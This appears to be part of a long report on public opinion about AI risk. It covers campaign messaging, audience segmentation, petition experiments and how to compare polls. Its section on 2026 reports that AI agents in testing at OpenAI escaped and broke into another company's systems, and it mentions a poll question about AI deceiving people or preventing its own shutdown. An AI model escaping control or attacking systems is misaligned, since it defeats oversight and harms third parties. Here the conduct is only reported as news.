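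By that standard, campaigns on concrete harms had failed too. In a June 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, a writer from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, described resistance to AI as "disparate and localized". The writer's examples concerned specific harms, such as the wrongful arrest of a man whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. Opposition to data centres has since grown much larger, but most of it has little to do with the capabilities of AI systems.

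Some people argue for warning about catastrophe directly. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Erik Hoel tells AI safety advocates to copy what works for climate activists, "which is basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". He argues that activists in 1970 did not need a complete plan for solving climate change before raising the alarm. But the comparison doesn't clearly favour talking only about extinction, because the climate movement also gained support by linking the long-term danger to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

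*Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* addresses a different audience, the people whom effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good) want to recruit. It proposes leading with the danger of extinction instead of moral philosophy about future generations. That pitch could recruit a few researchers and still fail with most voters. One commenter objected that it wouldn't persuade people who already believe they are working on something important and neglected, such as farm animal welfare. People who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement often raised a similar objection.

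Politicians may be another receptive audience. ControlAI, a campaign group with three staff at the time, used warnings about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The example comes from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder who opposes using extinction to mobilise the public and so has little reason to exaggerate the campaign's success.

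The best argument for talking about extinction is that people's fears determine what they will accept as a solution. Someone who joins a campaign because chatbots might harm children could be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a more capable system. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to measures that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. But they accept that politicians may stop at symbolic measures unless campaigners deliberately connect everyday harms to catastrophic risks. Those campaigners would eventually have to explain the larger danger, even if they didn't start with it.

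Campaigners may not have to choose a single theme. The themes compete in a MaxDiff survey because respondents who pick one message as best must reject three others, but outside the survey, one group can campaign on jobs while another campaigns on extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI danger seldom distracts from another, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines mostly support this for individual readers.

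### The people Seismic expects to act

Before testing messages, the Seismic Foundation looked for the people most likely to respond to them. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 adults each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. According to the press release for its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. About a third said AI made them hopeful about the future, a third were fearful, and the rest were in between.

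The foundation did not sort people by age or party. Respondents placed themselves on 15 scales, each running between two opposite statements, and the researchers grouped people with similar answers in three steps:

1. They combined scales on which people tended to give related answers, using principal component analysis. If people who fear for their jobs also tend to distrust AI companies, for instance, the method can summarise both answers in one number. The first three such numbers captured 49% of the variation in the answers.
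2. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the respondents as a set of overlapping clouds of points and estimates the centre, size and shape of each cloud.
3. They assigned each person to the cloud that he or she most probably belonged to.

The researchers chose the number of clouds using the Bayesian information criterion, −2 ln *L* + *k* ln *n*, where a lower value is better. *L* measures how well the model fits the answers, *k* is the number of quantities it estimates, and *n* is the number of respondents. Adding a cloud always lets the model fit better but also raises *k*, so the criterion favours an extra cloud only if the fit improves enough. This led them to twenty groups, with an average of about 500 people each. The result doesn't show that society contains twenty kinds of people, because fitting one large group with lopsided opinions can also take several clouds.

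The foundation then singled out five of the twenty as ready for civic action: Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes two of them in detail. Tech-Positive Urbanites mostly have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians, apparently the paper's name for Globalist Guardians, are older and richer than average, follow the news closely, and tend to vote and sign petitions. The group includes an estimated 31.2 million people, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

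The foundation chose these five groups partly because their members were more likely to take civic action, so their readiness to act is not a separate finding. Researchers who choose the most promising five of twenty groups also tend to overestimate them, because some groups score highly by luck and would score lower in a second survey. A habit of voting and signing petitions is also weak evidence that someone would act on AI. World Guardians, for example, worry about climate change more than the average respondent does and may prefer to spend their time on that.

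World Guardians also complicate the advice to avoid messages about extinction. According to the paper, they think about existential risks from AI, particularly in relation to AI making decisions in war (57%) and in politics (54%). The message test used a new American sample, and the paper reports the results by characteristics such as age and sex, not for the five groups. The researchers therefore haven't shown how World Guardians respond to messages about extinction, though they recommend both approaching this group and avoiding such messages.

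The foundation's figures can also change as other people repeat them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the foundation's survey found public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation's staff, citing the same survey among others, write that such concern is steady at around 60%. The two accounts may refer to different questions, but a reader who saw only one would think the matter more settled than it is.

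### Offering people a real petition

Asking people to sign a real petition avoids some of the problems with asking what they would do. Social Change Lab did this in March 2026, in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults that the same forum post describes. Participants spent time reading about harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Index |
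|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The extinction score does not mean that 14% of people would act. Social Change Lab probably scaled the index so that the top harm scored 100, which makes it another relative measure. Still, extinction came last in two studies by different organisations, using different methods in different countries. That is fairly good evidence that extinction motivates the average person less than other AI dangers. The results for jobs differ. They came first in the American test but well behind environmental damage in Britain, though Trippenbach and colleagues did not test any messages about the environment.

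More than a quarter of participants in the trial had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This is the most direct evidence of action on AI in any of these studies, but the forum post doesn't give the share who signed after reading about each harm. Readers of the text on extinction may have signed just as often as anyone else. Even the full results might not show whether signing rates differed between texts. Social Change Lab's funding application on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed eight groups per country. If the British trial had eight, each group would have contained about 430 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups' signing rates would be about 6 percentage points.

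According to the forum post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, which supports Hoel's advice about outrage. But Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, found that outrage predicted how widely a petition spread but not how many signatures it received. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that they studied posts on X about 24,785 Change.org petitions. If outraged posts reach more people without collecting more signatures, a smaller share of those people must be signing. The two results can both be true if angry readers are more likely to sign but angry posts also reach many people who merely enjoy being angry.

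The most careful experiments on persuasion and action concern causes other than AI risk, such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults for two studies. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, while a control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and submitted the form.

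The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, participants also gave the sponsoring organisation 8 pence more from a bonus payment. But the messages that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, a strategy based on giving people information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition, yet it was the worst of eight at getting people to sign:

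| Strategy in the second study | Increase in signing, in points |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan how they will act | 21.2 |
| Starting with small commitments and building up | 20.6 |
| Giving information about the issue | 16.2 |

Information still had a large effect, at 16.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues overstate their findings when they call attitude change and behaviour change uncorrelated. In the first study, they compared the two effects across 15 versions of the conversation and found a correlation of 0.05. With so few versions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. The interval is even wider in the second study, which compared eight strategies.

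Their data offer a plausible reason why changing opinions and prompting action might take different messages. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. If the same is true of AI, campaigners could gain more signatures by asking people who already want a pause than by convincing people who don't. They wouldn't necessarily need the most persuasive description of the danger, which is what the MaxDiff test looked for. The effects were fairly consistent across the eight petitions, including the one on nuclear disarmament, so a campaign about a possible catastrophe can evidently get people to sign.

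Signing a petition during a survey takes very little effort, and the participants were paid to listen. The experiments don't show whether similar conversations would lead anyone to attend a protest.

### From intention to action

Nobody has established a general ratio for converting stated intentions into expected behaviour. Battiston and colleagues' survey, where the petition link came late, produced about one signature for every 14 people who said they would sign. In Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of all participants signed. It would be misleading to apply the 14-to-1 ratio to other surveys, or to take stated intentions literally.

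The gap between what people say they would do and what they do is probably wider when the action demands more or can't be done right away. Someone who agrees to sign a petition can do it in a minute if the form is on the next page, but someone who agrees to join a protest has to remember the date, get time off and travel, and may not make it even if the answer was sincere. People also exaggerate to look like good citizens, as when they falsely claim to have voted. This affects all political surveys, but it may be worse for AI, because most respondents have never had the chance to protest about it and so can't base their answer on what they did last time.

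### Counting signatures and protesters

Campaigners and their critics often use public counts of action as a test of how much people care:

| Action | Count |
|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 calling for a pause in AI development | About 50,000 signatures |
| Petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, early 2026 | More than 1,800 signatures |
| PauseAI's largest protest, London, February 2026 | About 300 people |

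*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the London protest with the Pennsylvania petition, which stopped the project, and concludes that people's behaviour confirms Social Change Lab's result. The comparison is unfair because protesting takes far more effort than signing. The pause letter collected about 28 times as many signatures as the petition, so comparing signatures gives the opposite result.

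That comparison is no better, because anyone in the world with an internet connection could sign the letter, whereas the petition concerned one small town. To measure how strongly people respond to a cause, we need to divide the number who acted by the number who had the chance to, and none of these counts includes the second number. Suppose one campaign emails 10,000 people and 200 come to its protest, while another emails 100,000 and 300 come. The second protest is larger, but 2% of those emailed came to the first and only 0.3% to the second. Similarly, a growing count may mean that more people care, or that the organisers contacted more people.

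The number of people who acted can be misleading too. *Why They're Worried* (2023) surveyed early signatories of the pause letter about their reasons, and concluded that the 50,000 people who signed were almost certainly not all sure that AI poses an existential risk. Some may have signed because they feared for their jobs or disliked the companies. Messages to lawmakers are even harder to interpret, because an American who writes to both senators and a representative sends three messages. A campaign that reports 3,000 messages may have persuaded only 1,000 people, many of whom just added their names to a prewritten letter.

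In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the British branch of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial with over 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. Because they knew how many people were in the trial, they could calculate what share responded. A group such as PauseAI could use the same method to measure action on AI risk, by showing one audience an advertisement about extinction and another an advertisement about jobs, then counting how many people from each came to its next protest.

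## Public opinion after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped and broken into another company's systems, and it later paused some of its training. In September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with him.

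The incidents of 2026 gave people stronger reasons to take the danger seriously than almost any experiment could. They were real, stayed in the news for weeks and came with warnings from the companies. If people who see the danger more clearly also expect it sooner and do more about it, understanding, urgency and action should all have increased by the autumn. Pollsters asked many questions in September and October, but few of those questions had also been asked before the break-in.

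### Already worried before July

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability panel the same questions twice for its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). It interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. In both waves, about four in ten expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, and about two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

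The second wave is a convenient baseline because its interviews ended on 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's report on the incident, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The last two figures come from agree/disagree statements, so acquiescence probably inflates them. Agreement this high before any agents escape also leaves little room for later polls to show an increase.

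The institute's results by age are a reason for caution about its opt-in sample. Concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Probability panels show the opposite pattern. In Annenberg's second wave, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over, and Gallup also found that attitudes had soured most among young adults. The questions differ, and young likely voters may not resemble other young people. But Mercer found that bogus respondents in opt-in surveys often claim to be under 30, and they could have made the youngest group look less worried than it was. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but this would remove only part of the problem.

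Opinion of AI had also been getting more negative for over a year. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University pollsters in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Semafor describes a similar change in Gallup's polling with Bentley University, where the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly four in ten in 2026.

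Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, collected five recent probability surveys and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in every one. Four of the five ended before OpenAI identified its agents, so the surveys don't show that the incidents were the reason Americans viewed AI negatively in 2026.

### Testing a difference between two polls

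A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A three-point rise between polls of this size may be chance, so it doesn't establish that the warnings in September alarmed people.

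As with the Existential Risk Observatory's waves, the margin of error for the change has to combine the errors of both polls. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's sample was the same size as that of the June Reuters poll, for which Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,262 adults, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,262 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277), or 3.8 points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7.

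If opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because the unrounded figures behind 36% and 39% could be 2 to 4 points apart. Ipsos would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point rise.

The record high isn't much more convincing. If Ipsos asked the question every month from March to September and opinion stayed the same, the last of the seven results would be the highest by chance one time in seven. Journalists also tend to report whichever result has changed. Concern may have risen, but a reader can't tell from these two numbers.

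Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life covers a longer period. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, according to a Turkish newspaper report on the poll, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for the March poll of 1,397 people. The September poll of 1,202 people would have a margin of about 3.6 points, so the margin for the two-point change is √(3.3² + 3.6²), or 4.9 points.

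| Repeated question | Earlier | Later | Change in points | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres nearby (Annenberg) | 48.9%, Feb.–March | 60.6%, June–July | +11.8 ± 4.9 | None of the incidents |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65.4%, Feb.–March | 67.9%, June–July | +2.5 ± 4.7 | None of the incidents |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9%, Feb.–March | 39.5%, June–July | −2.4 ± 4.8 | None of the incidents |
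| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, September | −2 ± 4.9 | The break-in, and probably the calls to slow down |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August | 39%, September | +3 ± 3.8 | The calls to slow down |

Opposition to data centres is the only measure in the table whose change chance can't easily explain, and that change came before the incidents. Quinnipiac's result makes a rise of more than about 3 points between March and September unlikely. Its figure rose 9 points between April 2025 and September, but the whole increase had happened by March, so someone who compared only those two polls might wrongly attribute the rise to the escaped agents.

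The incidents may have had an effect that Quinnipiac's question missed, though. It asked about day-to-day life, and people could be horrified by agents breaking into a company without expecting it to affect their own day. The Reuters/Ipsos question is closer to the subject, but the August poll was taken after the break-in, so the comparison can show only the effect of later events. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, also reports growing concern.

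If Annenberg asked the same people about AI again after the incidents, it could detect smaller changes in opinion than separate polls can, and see who had changed their mind. Its margins of error are wider than the simple formula suggests, because its weighting makes 1,320 respondents about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. But most of its respondents answered twice, and people who oppose data centres in March usually still do in July. Comparing each person's two answers removes much of the variation between people, and reduced the margin of error for the change in views on data centres from 4.9 points to about 3.6.

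### Questions that only look the same

Comparing polls that ask similar questions about the speed of AI development can be misleading. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view. In October, 64% told the Associated Press-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Together, the polls appear to show that opinion did not change despite the AI incidents between them.

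Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Among those who expressed a view, 75% said "too quickly". In the AP-NORC results, "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" add up to 99%, so hardly anyone was unsure, probably because the question didn't encourage that answer. If the unsure are excluded, the share who thought AI was moving too fast fell by about ten points. If AP-NORC had offered the same option as Pew, its 64% might have been even lower. Neither comparison is good evidence that people became calmer about AI's speed after AI agents broke into a company.

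Question wording can affect results even between polls taken three weeks apart. In a poll from 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 69% of independents thought AI was moving too fast. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question between 29 May and 1 June, the figures were 71% and 59%. The earlier poll had no option for people who were unsure, whereas about a fifth of independents in the later poll chose none of the three answers about speed. The ten-point drop among independents therefore probably reflects the change in wording more than a change in opinion.

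Questions about stopping AI are harder still to compare, because support depends on the alternative. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. In mid-September, a Public First poll for Politico found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Campaigners could claim that support for a pause had more than doubled since June or that it had fallen, depending on which June figure they compared with the 48%.

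### What people took from the news

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. That's a large share, even if some of them claimed to have followed news they had never heard of. But someone who knows that Amodei wants to slow down may still not understand why an AI agent would break into a company that nobody had told it to attack.

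An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos gave better evidence of what people had learned from the incidents. It asked 2,545 adults from a probability panel about several possible consequences of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Job losses came second at 65%, and human extinction came last at 33%. Hacking may have ranked first because AI agents had hacked a company that summer, but people have worried about hackers for decades. Without results for the same question from the spring, it is impossible to know whether hacking had moved up the list.

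Americans also seem to fear people who use AI more than AI itself. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw the same pattern in the university's September poll. The incident in July was alarming because no person had ordered the attack. Few people may have absorbed this, or they may have understood it and still think, reasonably, that criminals are the more common problem.

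Several polls asked about the end of humanity that autumn, and their results depend on how strong an answer they count:

| Answer in September or October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Public First) | 17% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos) | 33% |
| "Very" concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 38% |
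| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Public First) | 63% |
| "Very" or "somewhat" concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |

Roser describes Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Concern doesn't show how likely people think the danger is, but readers of Roser's sentence will probably imagine a more definite belief. The word "potentially" also makes concern easy to admit to.

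The share of people on Prolific who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction did rise, from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in the Existential Risk Observatory's latest wave. This is the best sign in any of these polls that the events of 2026 made more people think of the danger. But the rise spans the whole first half of the year as well as the incidents, and each wave had only about 300 volunteers.

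People who think about the danger may also have a film in mind. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, explained the fear of losing control of AI by describing *The Terminator*, though his own main worry was self-driving trucks. Pollsters could find out whether people learned anything from the incidents by repeating Bryson Gillette's questions from autumn 2025 on whether AI can deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of adults answered each question correctly then, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

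### From "too fast" to doing something

The answer "too fast" does not show when a respondent expects AI to become dangerous. A person who expects dangerous AI in 2060 may think companies are rushing, while someone who expects it in 2028 may think the speed is fine. Kelly Opp, a Republican from Albuquerque whom the Associated Press also interviewed, expects AI to keep progressing fast and says "the speed doesn't really bother me".

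Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that a slight majority said AI had developed faster than they expected. This is closer to a belief about timelines, because people surprised by past progress have a reason to expect the next steps sooner too. But they may think the surprising part is over, and the poll was taken months before the break-in. The autumn polls described here asked about speed, concern and policy, but not about when people expected advanced AI or a catastrophe, so it is unknown whether the incidents made people expect either one sooner.

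There is much more evidence on policy support. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while about a third were unsure or didn't answer. Since 69% had followed the news about the companies' calls, at least 24% of respondents must have both followed the news and favoured a slowdown. The others who favoured a slowdown may also have followed the news, or may have first heard of the idea in the survey.

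CBS News reports that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely and that people generally preferred to slow it down. Most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to give some of it up. Someone who wants both might support an international agreement but oppose a law that restrains only American companies. A poll question only about whether slowing down is good would miss this difference.

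A question is more informative when it mentions a drawback. In September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave this figure the same prominence as the concern about human survival. However, the burden falls mainly on companies, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run them, which makes the rules easier to support.

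None of these questions measured willingness to act. After the midterm elections, only about 1% of people said that AI had driven their vote. The AI Policy Institute found in June that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can predict this about the country without planning to do anything themselves.

Some of them may not know what they could do. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said. About four in ten respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI, as did about half in the ABC News poll. People who trust neither the companies nor the politicians to deal with a new danger could organise or give up. Asking respondents what they think an ordinary person could achieve would help to distinguish the two responses.

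### Liberals and conservatives

Average opinion can stay the same while the opinions of groups diverge. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

A three-year comparison can't show whether liberals became more worried before or after the break-in. Other polls suggest that at least part of the split is recent, although their questions differ. In Annenberg's second wave, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country differed by 5 points. In Pew's June poll, the shares who were more concerned than excited about AI differed by 7 points. In October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told ABC News and its partners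 that AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

Party leaders may have helped cause this. The Pulse of NH notes that Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and in September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Republicans could easily have become less worried if someone they trusted told them that the escaped agents didn't matter, while the same news alarmed Democrats.

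But CBS News found in mid-September that views on AI didn't closely follow partisanship, and in Public First's poll that week, 17% of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The parties were already far apart on regulation before the incidents, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans in Annenberg's second wave saying the government had done too little. In October, ABC News and its partners asked a slightly different question and found 80% and 54%.

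If Democrats became more worried and Republicans less, Quinnipiac's overall figure could have stayed near 55% even though the incidents had changed many people's minds. Comparing its March and September answers by party would show whether that happened. If it did, a more serious incident might also fail to unite the public behind stricter rules, because many Americans will hear about it from the same politicians.
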